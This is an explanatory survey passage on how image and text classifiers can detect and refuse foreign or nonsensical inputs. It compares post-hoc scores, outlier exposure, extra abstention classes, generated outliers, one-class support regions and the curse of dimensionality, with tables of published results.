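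Very strange inputs can be easy to reject. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a collection of 3.1 million images, tests GRAM, a score that checks whether the correlations between features, at many layers of the network, stay within the range seen in training. GRAM accepted 36% of the "near" images, 20% of the "far" ones and none of the "extreme" ones. ViM accepted 45%, 32% and 16%. The pattern is similar for detectors built on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. One in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) accepted no MNIST digits as CIFAR-10 photographs, but 37% of pictures from CIFAR-100, whose classes are more similar to CIFAR-10's.

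*Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) explains the difference by which features an input activates. A far input activates fewer class-specific features, so a summary of the whole feature vector is enough to detect it. A near input activates much the same features as a valid one. A digit classifier should therefore reject a chicken more easily than the letter K, although the large differences between far sets suggest this is only a rough guide.

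### The score has to suit the classifier

Krumpl and colleagues, who found accuracy to be an unreliable guide to detection across 56 versions of ResNet-50, also measured what explained the variance in AUROC. The kind of foreign input (near, far, extreme or synthetic) explained 34%. The particular pairing of score and classifier explained another 21%, more than either the score or the classifier did alone. Without the near inputs, which most scores detect poorly, the pairing's share rose to 33%.

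SCALE had the best average rank across the 56 classifiers, but this was only 5.15 out of 21, so it was often several places below first. Several scores, including SCALE, had their best or nearly best results on the ResNet-50 trained with the original method, the classifier researchers usually use to develop scores. More recent training methods change the feature values that those scores rely on. GRAM came second with an average rank of 6.54, and its results varied less. Its AUROC was on average 1.7 percentage points lower on the other classifiers than on the original ResNet-50.

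This makes a published ranking hard to use for someone adding a detector to an existing classifier. A score that worked on someone else's ResNet-50 may not work on theirs, and they would have to test it on foreign inputs to find out. If they had representative foreign inputs, though, they might not need a post-hoc score.

### Whether these scores measure the right thing

Li and colleagues argue that changing the score doesn't fix the underlying problem. We want to know whether an input comes from a different distribution, but feature-based scores measure whether its features are unusual, and logit-based scores measure whether its label is uncertain. These properties often occur together, but they don't have to, because the classifier has only learned to separate the known classes from each other.

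To illustrate this, they trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', so the network had apparently not learned any feature that separates the two. It didn't need one to tell cats from airplanes and trucks. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. No other formula applied to those features could do much better, because the information needed to separate dogs from cats is mostly missing from them.

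Li and colleagues measured how much of the error on ImageNet classifiers comes from *indistinguishable features*. They trained an *oracle*, a linear classifier, on the labeled features of both valid and foreign pictures, and tested it on new pictures from the same two sets. An ordinary detector has no access to foreign pictures in advance, so the oracle's performance estimates the best that any detector could do with those features. They attribute the oracle's remaining error to indistinguishable features.

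Next they gave the Mahalanobis score a smaller advantage. They again used both valid and foreign pictures, but only to find the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions in feature space that gave the score its best AUROC. The score then used those directions and ignored the rest. The improvement over the ordinary Mahalanobis score is the error due to *irrelevant features*. With $A$ for AUROC, the whole error splits into three parts:

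$$1 - A_{\text{Mah}} = \underbrace{(1 - A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{selected}} - A_{\text{Mah}})}_{\text{irrelevant}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{selected}})}_{\text{other}}$$

Ignoring the irrelevant directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. In the vision transformers, it closed almost the whole gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle. So the features in those networks often did contain the information, but the score obscured it by including irrelevant differences.

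It is hard to know which directions to keep. For one of the transformers, Li and colleagues chose the best 32 directions for detecting ImageNet-OOD, a near set made by Yang and colleagues. The AUROC rose on that set but fell on textures and on iNaturalist, a set of plants and animals. The right directions depend on which foreign inputs will arrive, and that cannot be determined from valid pictures alone. ViM, which chooses its directions from valid pictures, did no better than plain Mahalanobis on the transformers, and sometimes did worse.

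Scores based on logits have these problems too, because the logits are computed from the features. They can also make a valid input look foreign when its label is uncertain. Many ImageNet photographs have uncertain labels because they show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse. When Li and colleagues compared only these multi-label photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC fell to around 0.6.

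Conversely, a classifier can give a foreign input a confident label. Several classifiers were as confident about pictures in the "Striped" category of the textures set as about valid photographs, and every logit-based score that Li and colleagues tried did about as well as guessing at telling the two apart. Across 14 classifiers and three foreign sets, the top softmax probability accepted an average of 66.5% of foreign pictures at the 95% threshold. The averages for maximum logit, energy and entropy (which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread) were also above 60%.

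Similar failures occurred with BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Given sentence pairs from two other collections, it accepted 95% to 96% of those from SNLI, which consists of image captions, as a useless score would. For QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, the paper's results table gives 83% to 88%, although its text says above 92%.

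However, SNLI is a poor test of whether a model can refuse nonsense. Its pairs have the same three labels as BART's training data, so they are valid inputs in an unfamiliar style, like the chalk 7. QNLI is a better test because its task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, which none of those labels describes.

### Combined scores, ensembles and larger models

If features and logits fail on different inputs, combining them should help. Li and colleagues tried the simplest combination, adding the Mahalanobis score to the top softmax probability after putting both on the same scale. This improved detection of textures for some classifiers but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM did not consistently outperform simpler methods either. Combining scores cannot help with dogs whose features resemble those of cats, since both scores are computed from the same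 features.

Another common proposal is to train several networks and abstain when they disagree. The total uncertainty of such an *ensemble* has two parts:

$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p_\theta)\big]}_{\text{doubt within each network}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\theta)}_{\text{disagreement between networks}}$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the prediction of the network with weights $\theta$, and $H$ is the entropy. Suppose two networks both give (0.5, 0.5) for a picture. The total is 1 bit, and all of it comes from uncertainty within each network, as one would expect for an ambiguous digit. If one network gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the total is again 1 bit, but 0.53 bits of it come from disagreement between the networks. Disagreement seems a better sign of a foreign input than uncertainty within each network, because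 it suggests that the training data did not determine the answer.

Li and colleagues object that the networks in an ensemble can disagree only about which known class to choose. If both networks give the dog a 99% probability of being a truck, they agree, so the ensemble accepts the dog. They add that disagreement should shrink as valid training data accumulates, because more data determines the weights more precisely, even though foreign inputs remain just as foreign. They tested this by keeping a network's features fixed and estimating the uncertainty in its last layer alone. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached that of a single network.

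This experiment is convincing when only a last layer is trained on fixed features, but the general argument is weaker. If all of each network is trained, even unlimited valid data may not make the networks agree about a chicken, because the training loss does not constrain their outputs for it.

Larger models help. With the top softmax probability, a ResNet-50 accepted 77% of the pictures in ImageNet-OOD, while DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a much larger model pretrained on internet-scale data, accepted 56%. With the maximum logit, the ResNet-50 accepted 80% and DINOv2 accepted 45%. But even for the larger model, the oracle's error was above 5%, and the best post-hoc score did much worse than the oracle.

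Some of the gain from pretraining may also come from the model having already seen the foreign classes. Li and colleagues noticed a jump in AUROC on ImageNet-OOD for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which Yang and colleagues drew the ImageNet-OOD images. This exposure is useful if the foreign inputs a system will meet are common objects, because a large enough collection will probably include them. There is less reason to expect the same gain on inputs that no one has photographed.

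### How useful the scores are anyway

A score that measures the wrong thing can still be useful if it usually tracks the right one. Li and colleagues accept that these methods sometimes get reasonable results on benchmarks. Their average of over 60% covers only simple scores based on logits. SCALE accepted 25% of far pictures on a ResNet-50, and just 10% of those from iNaturalist.

The criticism that a score measures doubt about the label also applies to some scores much more than others. Krumpl and colleagues tested how well three scores separate foreign pictures from valid ones that the classifier gets right, and how well they separate foreign pictures from valid ones that it gets wrong. The table gives the average AUROC over their 56 classifiers.

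| Score | Right answers vs. wrong answers | Right answers vs. foreign pictures | Wrong answers vs. foreign pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

As Li and colleagues would predict, the top softmax probability is good at finding the classifier's mistakes but often confuses them with foreign pictures. GRAM contains no information about whether the classifier is right, but it distinguishes foreign pictures from correctly read digits and from misread ones about equally well. The softmax score may be better for making the model abstain whenever it would be wrong, as Guérin and colleagues recommend, because it catches misread digits and some of the chickens. Telling users that their picture shows no digit requires something more like GRAM.

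Some of the "irreducible" error may also be reducible, because the oracle is linear and uses only the last hidden layer. A more flexible oracle might find differences that the linear one misses. In many networks, the last hidden layer averages each feature over all positions in the picture, which discards information about how the feature varies across it. The DAVIS method of Hassan and colleagues adds a measure of that variation back. On Swin-B, this cut the share of far pictures that the nearest-neighbour score accepted from 69% to 37%, and the share of NINCO pictures from 77% to 51%.

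The scores still do poorly on near inputs, where even the improved method accepts half of the foreign pictures. Choosing a score also remains a problem. SCALE's 25% on ResNet-50 and 98% on Swin-B come from the same formula, and without foreign inputs to test on, its user may not know which result to expect. The reply therefore holds only for far inputs and a score known to suit the classifier.

Bad results can also come from a badly built test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a document classifier whose detector had an AUROC of 0.33, far below chance. The supposedly foreign class, office memos, had been in the training data, so scoring memos as familiar was correct. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the classifier, the AUROC rose to 0.91. An audit of 24 standard benchmark pairings flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and Balachandran attributes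 that flag to the difficulty of the pairing rather than to a leak.

With that mistake corrected, Balachandran found the same kind of gap as Li and colleagues. The experiments covered 19 settings with documents, text and other data, and measured how a network's features respond when parts of the network are switched off. A linear classifier trained on labelled foreign examples separated them from valid inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. No detector fitted only to valid inputs closed the gap. The networks' responses usually differed between valid and foreign inputs, but finding the difference required examples of foreign inputs.

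## Training with examples of inputs to refuse

If a detector needs examples of foreign inputs, developers can supply some during training. In the discussion of "Humans are very reliable agents", Ash Gray asked what happens if a network also trains on random noise and abstract shapes, all labelled "garbage". Researchers call such training examples *outliers*. Their methods differ mainly in what they train the network to output for an outlier.

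### An extra class

The most direct method adds a class $K+1$, meaning "none of these", to the $K$ known classes. Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, train such a network with the ordinary cross-entropy loss on both kinds of picture:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\sim\,\text{valid}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\,\sim\,\text{outliers}}\big[-\log p_{K+1}(x)\big]$$

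Ordinary training lacks the second term. An outlier picture adds about 6.9 to the loss if the network gives it a 0.1% probability of being "none of these", and 0.01 if the network gives it 99%. After training, the model abstains whenever $p_{K+1}$ is above a threshold.

Thulasidasan and colleagues added 100,000 varied photographs from the web to the CIFAR-10 training set, then tested the network on collections it had not seen. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the foreign pictures, the network wrongly rejected 2.0% of valid pictures when the foreign ones were house numbers and 0.2% when they were scenes. With CIFAR-100 as the valid set, these figures rose to 40% and 23%.

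A single abstention class may not cover outliers as varied as cars and static. Its logit is a weighted sum of the features, so it rises in one direction of feature space, and an outlier whose features point elsewhere may not raise it. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021) therefore gives each skin condition among its outliers its own abstention class. At test time, only the total probability of these classes matters, so an unfamiliar condition can fall into any of them.

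### Equal probabilities for outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, keep the original $K$ classes and train the network to be undecided about outliers. Their loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\sim\,\text{valid}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\,\sim\,\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x)\Big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers count (0.5 in their image experiments). The second term is smallest when every class gets $1/K$. With three classes, equal probabilities give $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, while (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) gives about 3.08. The model then abstains when its top probability is low.

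This is the output Dupont wanted a digit classifier to give for the chicken. It is not a true "none of these", but it works as a signal to abstain.

Hendrycks and colleagues briefly fine-tuned trained classifiers with outliers, which were varied photographs for the image classifiers and Wikipedia sentences for the text classifier. None of the foreign sets used for testing appeared in training. The table gives the AUROC of the top softmax probability, averaged over those sets.

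| Valid inputs | Ordinary training | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.83 | 0.98 |

*AOE* (2026) argues that training a network to assign equal probabilities to every class for outliers shrinks the margins between classes too much. It instead uses a softened version of the network's own prediction as the target, so the prediction for an outlier can still reflect some of its resemblance to a known class. According to the paper, the advantage fades when the outliers are far from every known class, because the softened prediction is then already close to uniform.

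### Shrinking the features

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, arrived at nearly the same loss in the same year. Their *entropic open-set loss* $J_E$ is the ordinary loss for a valid picture and the equal-probabilities penalty for an outlier, without the weight $\lambda$:

$$J_E(x) = \begin{cases} -\log p_y(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is valid, with label } y \\[2pt] -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is an outlier} \end{cases}$$

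They had noticed that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce shorter feature vectors. In a digit classifier with two features, the average length was 95 for digits and 32 for characters from the Devanagari script. Their second loss, the *objectosphere loss*, exaggerates the difference:

$$J_R(x) = J_E(x) + \lambda \begin{cases} \max(\xi - \lVert h(x)\rVert,\, 0)^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is valid} \\[2pt] \lVert h(x)\rVert^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is an outlier} \end{cases}$$

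Here $h(x)$ is the feature vector and $\xi$ is the minimum length it should have for valid inputs. If $\xi$ is 50, a digit whose feature vector has length 30 gets a penalty of $400\lambda$, and one with length 60 gets none. An outlier gets a penalty at any length above zero.

If the last layer has no bias terms, a feature vector of zero makes every logit zero, so all the classes get equal probability. The entropic loss alone can also produce equal probabilities with long feature vectors, if they point in a direction that doesn't affect the logits. A small change to such a vector could then produce a confident answer, which the length penalty prevents.

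Dhamija and colleagues trained the digit classifier with handwritten Latin letters as outliers. In a second experiment, they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with half of CIFAR-100's broad categories as outliers and tested it on the other half. The table shows the percentage of valid pictures that each network accepted and classified correctly at a threshold that accepted 1% of the foreign pictures.

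| Training | Digits vs. Devanagari | Digits vs. CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10 vs. rest of CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs. house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 8 | 93 | 23 | 46 |
| Extra class | 75 | 97 | 34 | 48 |
| Entropic open-set | 96 | 98 | 35 | 43 |
| Objectosphere | 97 | 98 | 36 | 51 |

The gain was large against Devanagari and modest against CIFAR-10, but against house numbers the entropic loss did worse than training without outliers. Multiplying the softmax probability by the feature length raised the objectosphere results to 43% and 55% in the last two columns, so the model still refused or misclassified about half of the valid images.

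### What these methods learn

Dhamija and colleagues found that the extra class did worse than their losses, while Thulasidasan and colleagues found that it mostly did better than outlier exposure. The latter used published figures for outlier exposure, so differences in training could explain some of the gap. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) trained the methods with the same outliers and architecture and, except for one method that fine-tunes an existing classifier, the same schedule, and the differences mostly disappeared. Averaged over five combinations of valid set and outliers, FPR@95 was 61% for ordinary classifiers and about 19% for both the extra class and outlier exposure.

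They also explain why. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the probability that the extra-class network gives to the known classes together is

$$p(\text{valid} \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{valid})\,\pi}{p(x \mid \text{valid})\,\pi + p(x \mid \text{outlier})\,(1-\pi)},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of valid pictures in training. Outlier exposure estimates the same quantity but mixes it with the class probabilities. Its ideal output for class $k$ is

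$$p_k(x) = p(\text{valid} \mid x)\; p(k \mid x, \text{valid}) + \frac{1}{K}\big(1 - p(\text{valid} \mid x)\big).$$

The mixing loses information. Suppose a digit classifier sees a scrawl that is certainly a digit but is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9. Its top probability is 0.5. If it instead sees a shape that has a 4/9 chance of being a digit, and is clearly a 7 if it is one, its top probability is $\frac{4}{9} + \frac{1}{10}\cdot\frac{5}{9} = 0.5$. Outlier exposure scores the two alike, while a classifier with an extra "none of these" class gives that class 0% for the scrawl and 56% for the other shape. The extra class is therefore better for a system that needs to tell its users why it abstained.

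Mixing can also help when later inputs differ from the training outliers, because the classifier's own uncertainty provides a second signal. As a compromise for unknown conditions, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend training with the extra class but using the highest probability among the known classes as the detector score.

### When later inputs do not resemble the outliers

The formula for $p(\text{valid} \mid x)$ compares the valid pictures only with the outliers someone chose for training. Suppose training uses equal numbers of each, and a strange new picture has a density of $10^{-6}$ under the valid distribution and $10^{-9}$ under the outlier distribution. The picture is extremely unlikely under both, yet the ideal network assigns a 99.9% probability that it is valid. If both densities are zero, the formula is undefined.

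Li and colleagues trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra class. They then tested it on the other 96 classes. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but did not reliably do the same with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. As with the dogs mistaken for cats, training had not required the network to tell these animals from porcupines.

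Noise is an even worse choice of outlier than cups, which counts against the first part of Gray's suggestion. When Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to valid pictures and used the results as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. Random pixels differ from photographs in so many ways that a network can separate the two without learning much about either.

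Outliers that resemble the valid inputs are usually more informative. Dhamija and colleagues found that a digit classifier trained with letters as outliers also rejected photographs, but training with photographs did not teach it to reject letters. The network has to learn something about the shapes of digits to reject letters, whereas it may be able to reject photographs just by detecting that the background isn't black.

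Text classifiers can also learn such shortcuts. Hendrycks and colleagues got much better results after they processed the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the classifiers' valid inputs. But outliers that resemble valid inputs are not enough on their own. When the researchers gave the hardest outliers more weight, detection of the hardest foreign pictures improved, but detection of noise got slightly worse.

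Good outliers can also be hard to find. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a system that detects defects in industrial machines from their sound. Recordings of healthy machines are plentiful, but faults are rare, so there may be only a few examples to train on. One could instead collect outliers from the inputs that a deployed system receives, which should resemble later ones. A method called WOODS trains on this unlabelled mixture of valid and foreign inputs. Shah simulated such a mixture for the apple-leaf classifier, and WOODS had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.87. Outlier exposure scored higher with the same foreign photographs when they were labelled as foreign during training.

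### How far varied outliers transfer

A real system would use more than two classes of outlier, and the added variety makes a large difference. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from 10, 30 and 50 classes of CIFAR-100. The area under the precision-recall curve, another measure on which 100% is perfect, was 78.5% with 10 classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. The number of pictures mattered less than their variety. In their main experiments, cutting the outliers to 50,000 pictures barely affected the results.

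Training with varied outliers can also help with inputs quite unlike any of them. Using photographs of natural scenes and objects as outliers raised a house-number classifier's AUROC against emojis and other icons from 0.964 to 0.998. Bitterwolf and colleagues used varied photographs as outliers for CIFAR-10, and their results show the extent and limits of this benefit. The table gives the FPR@95 as a percentage.

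| Foreign pictures | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | Extra class |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 48 | 10 | 2 |
| Classrooms | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces | 76 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Smooth noise | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60 | 54 | 72 |

The networks learned to reject smooth noise perfectly, though they had been trained only on photographs. But CIFAR-100, the near set, remained difficult, and the extra class worsened performance on it. With the two sets swapped, the classifier accepted 81% of foreign pictures after ordinary training, 85% with outlier exposure and 94% with the extra class. Hendrycks and colleagues had a similar result when they tested a classifier of 365 kinds of scene on 69 other kinds. Outlier exposure raised its AUROC only from 0.62 to 0.63.

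Refusing nonsensical inputs is easier when the classifier's task is narrow. Shah gave the apple-leaf classifier an extra class, trained on 1,600 photographs of varied objects that ImageNet classifiers tend to misclassify confidently. Its AUROC was at least 0.999 against cars, textures and flowers, none of which it had seen in training, well above the scores for softmax or one-vs-all outputs. At the 95% threshold, it accepted 0.1% of the flowers and none of the cars or textures. Outlier exposure with the same 1,600 photographs reached an AUROC of only 0.83 to 0.93. The difference may partly reflect the training procedure, since Shah trained the extra-class network anew from general-purpose weights but only lightly fine-tuned the outlier-exposure network.

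The extra class probably did so well because photographs of apple leaves look much alike, so the network could learn fairly precisely what they look like. The images in CIFAR-10 don't share a common look. Shah did not test the network on leaves from other crops, which a farmer might well photograph and which would be much harder to reject.

Using varied outliers in training helps less when the valid inputs are also varied. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as valid inputs and 800 others as outliers. Plain outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.86 and an FPR@95 of 69%. The paper's method lowered the FPR@95 to 64% but also lowered the AUROC to 0.81.

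Some published evidence also overstates transfer. Zhang and colleagues report that the training outliers and the foreign test pictures shared categories in an earlier version of their benchmark. The network only had to recognise classes it had already learned to refuse, so the test was ordinary classification. The current version keeps the categories separate.

### Outliers made by generative models

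If near inputs are hard to refuse and real examples of them are scarce, one can try to generate them. Early attempts gave small gains. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a method that trains an image generator alongside the classifier to produce pictures near the classifier's decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.90, while training with real photographs raised it to 0.97.

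Image generators have improved greatly since then. *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which makes pictures by gradually removing noise. The method represents the valid pictures as features in a space linked to text, then takes the features closest to the boundary between two classes and pushes them across it. The diffusion model turns the results into pictures, which the classifier trains on as outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the valid set, the average FPR@95 was 40%, about 30 percentage points below that of the best earlier method tested.

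*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) starts from valid pictures. A model that handles both images and text supplies a description, and a diffusion model edits the picture to fit it. The classifier's energy score guides the editing towards pictures that count as foreign. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure and Transfer Learning* (2026) also generates unfamiliar examples, but for systems that locate objects in a scene. It gives all the generated objects one extra label, so that the system learns to detect them instead of treating them as background.

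Generating outliers is a good way to get more pictures close to the valid ones, but a person or program still has to choose what to generate. *GOOD* (2025), which steers a diffusion model towards sparse regions of the classifier's feature space, acknowledges that the distribution the generator learned may limit the variety of its outliers. Crossing a boundary between two known classes also does not guarantee a nonsensical picture. Many pictures between a 4 and a 9 are ambiguous digits, which a digit classifier should not learn to treat as "none of these".

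### The cost in accuracy

Training on outliers often lowers accuracy on valid inputs only slightly or not at all. In experiments by Bitterwolf and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier was 95.2% accurate with ordinary training, 95.1% with outlier exposure and 95.2% with an extra class. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training with outliers from the start improved accuracy by almost one percentage point.

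Outlier exposure may make a model worse at handling valid inputs that look different from its training set. Li and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with and without it, using pictures from 597 other classes as outliers. They tested the classifiers on photographs of the same kinds of object from two other collections, and on CIFAR-10 pictures degraded by blur, snow, fog and other corruptions. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these images by more than 10 percentage points. It improved detection of images to refuse from most of the datasets they tried, but not of MNIST digits.

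A likely reason is that the training loss teaches the network to make uncertain predictions on a wide range of photographs, and an unfamiliar photograph of a dog can look more like those than like the dogs in CIFAR-10. The choice of test sets may exaggerate the effect, because both of the other collections, like the outliers, take photographs from ImageNet. The network could have learned to associate the look of ImageNet pictures with having no answer, but that would not explain a drop in accuracy on the corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures. Li and colleagues also found lower accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, contrary to the earlier papers, so the size of the drop seems to depend on the outliers and the details of training.

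The outliers may also include valid inputs by mistake. Letters are useful outliers for a digit classifier, but a handwritten O is often identical to a zero. If a round shape appears equally often among the zeros and the outliers, the ideal network gives it a 50% probability of being "none of these", and a cautious threshold will then refuse genuine zeros. Hendrycks and colleagues removed letters such as "O" and "l" from one of their test sets for this reason. Training sets that use letters as outliers should leave them out too, although the network will then read every O as a zero.

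## Estimating where valid inputs lie

Training with outliers works best when someone can predict which inputs the model should refuse. The alternative is to model the valid inputs and refuse everything else, which requires no examples of nonsense. One can estimate either the region that valid inputs occupy or their density at each point in the input space.

### Drawing a region around the examples

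As the fooling images suggest, an ordinary classifier assigns far too much of the input space to each class. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, has asked for a narrower concept than the simplest rule that separates, say, burritos from everything else. Given five examples of burritos, the concept should include all five, exclude all non-burritos and cover as little else as possible, while leaving room for a new burrito that differs slightly from the examples.

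A *union of balls*, which Devroye and Wise studied in 1980, is perhaps the simplest region of this kind. Place a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around each of the $n$ training inputs, and accept anything that falls inside at least one ball:

$$\hat S = \bigcup_{i=1}^{n} \{x : \lVert x - x_i \rVert \le \varepsilon\}$$

In other words, the model accepts an input if its nearest training example is at most $\varepsilon$ away. This is the nearest-neighbour score again, but with distances measured between raw inputs instead of between a classifier's features. If the radius $\varepsilon$ is zero, the model refuses every digit that is not in the training set, and if it is large enough, the model accepts the chicken. The radius should shrink as the training set grows, but slowly enough that the balls still cover the gaps between examples.

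A union of balls trusts every example. If a clerk has labelled one torn stamp as a digit, the stamp gets a ball of its own. A *minimum-volume set* avoids this by leaving out a chosen share of the probability. It is the smallest region that holds at least a share $\beta$ of the valid inputs:

$$G_\beta = \arg\min_G \,\{\text{volume}(G) : P(G) \ge \beta\}$$

For a one-dimensional standard normal distribution and $\beta = 0.95$, the smallest region is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96. The interval from −1.645 upwards also holds 95% of the probability, but it is infinitely long. In general, the smallest region consists of the points where the density is above some threshold. If it included one patch and left out a denser one of the same volume, swapping them would capture more probability without increasing the volume.

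Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, introduced a method for finding a simple region of this kind without estimating the density first. The user of this *one-class support vector machine* chooses a number $\nu$, which is meant to limit the probability that a valid input falls outside the region. The method measures similarity with a *kernel*, such as $k(x, x') = e^{-\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 / c}$, which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. It accepts $x$ if

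$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x) \ge \rho.$$

The kernel implicitly maps each input to a point in a space with many more dimensions. Training sets the threshold $\rho$ and the weights $\alpha_i$ by finding a flat boundary in that space that separates most of the points from the origin and lies as far from the origin as possible. The weights are never negative, they sum to one, and none can exceed $1/(\nu n)$. With 60,000 digits and $\nu = 0.05$, the cap is 1/3,000, so at least 3,000 digits must have some weight, and at most 3,000 can lie outside the region. The rest can have zero weight, and those that do can be discarded after training. As $\nu$ approaches 1, the weights become equal, and the sum becomes a *kernel density estimate*, which places a small bump on each training input and adds up the bumps.

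The kernel's width $c$ plays the same role as the radius of the balls. A small $c$ produces separate regions around the examples, while a large one produces a single smooth region. If the region is too tight, the model will refuse some held-out digits. Testing on those digits can't detect a region that is too loose, because a model that accepts every input accepts all of them.

### Penalising volume

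Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has proposed building the preference for a small region into an ordinary classifier. The classifier would have an "unknown" output, and its training loss would include a penalty for the share of the input space that it assigns to any other class:

$$\text{total loss} = L(\theta) + \lambda_1 R(\theta) + \lambda_2 \hat V(\theta)$$

Here $L$ is the usual classification loss for the weights $\theta$, $R$ penalises complexity, and $\hat V$ increases with the volume assigned to known classes. Without $R$, the best solution would be a contorted region that contains only the training pictures. $L$ is needed because otherwise the best solution would be to label everything unknown. If the model labels a kind of digit unknown when it appears often in training, the classification loss eventually outweighs the volume penalty, and the region expands to include that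 kind of digit.

Turner acknowledges that the volume is hard to compute. It is easy for a decision tree. If a tree takes one grey pixel with 256 possible shades and outputs "unknown" above 127 and "dog" otherwise, "dog" takes up exactly half the space. There is no such shortcut for a neural network, and a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has about $10^{473{,}000}$ possible values, which is too many to check. Random samples would almost never include a picture of a cat. The share would also be so small that its effect on the loss would be negligible, so $\hat V$ would have to rescale it somehow.

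His preferred workaround uses a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), a pair of networks trained together. One compresses each input to a short list of numbers, the *latent code*, and the other reconstructs the input from the code. The classifier would work on the codes, and the penalty would apply to volume in the space of codes. In many dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface. If 10,000 points are scattered evenly through a ball of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions, the one closest to the centre is typically 0.99 away from it. Turner therefore suggests probing inwards from the outside until the classifier stops answering "unknown", and ignoring the interior. With $k$ latent dimensions and $g$ grid points along each, this takes $k\,g^{k-1}$ lines of probes. With ten points along each dimension, that is 300 lines for three dimensions and ten billion for ten.

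The workaround also requires the VAE to give unfamiliar inputs different codes from familiar ones, as Turner points out. Training a VAE only on digits doesn't particularly encourage this. The VAE might give the chicken the same code as a 5, just as the classifier of cats, airplanes and trucks gave dogs the features of cats.

Even if someone could compute the volume exactly, it would barely reflect whether a classifier rejects anything other than static. Almost all possible images look like static, so a classifier that rejects static but accepts every photograph ever taken already assigns a negligible share of the space to known classes. Rejecting chickens as well would barely change that share. The same weakness affects a standard way to find minimum-volume sets, which is to train a classifier to separate real examples from artificial points scattered uniformly over the input space. For images,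 this amounts to using static as outliers, which works badly.

### The cost of dimension

All of these methods need examples near every part of the region they are trying to find, and the number needed can grow very quickly with the number of input dimensions. A square with sides of length 1 contains 100 cells with sides of 0.1, so 60,000 examples, the size of the MNIST training set, would average 600 per cell. A ten-dimensional cube has $10^{10}$ such cells, and the same examples would reach at most about one in 170,000. An MNIST image has 28 by 28 pixels, so its input space has 784 dimensions and $10^{784}$ cells.

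The theory of set estimation gives a similar picture. *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function* (2019) cites a result on the union of balls for supports with smooth enough boundaries and a density that stays above zero. The *Hausdorff distance*, which is the furthest that any point of either region lies from the other, shrinks in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{1/p},$$

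where $p$ is the number of dimensions. The table gives this quantity for 60,000 examples. It leaves out a constant factor, so the values show how quickly the guarantee weakens, not the actual error.

| Dimensions | Cells of side 0.1 | $(\log n / n)^{1/p}$ for $n = 60{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.014 |
| 5 | $10^5$ | 0.18 |
| 10 | $10^{10}$ | 0.42 |
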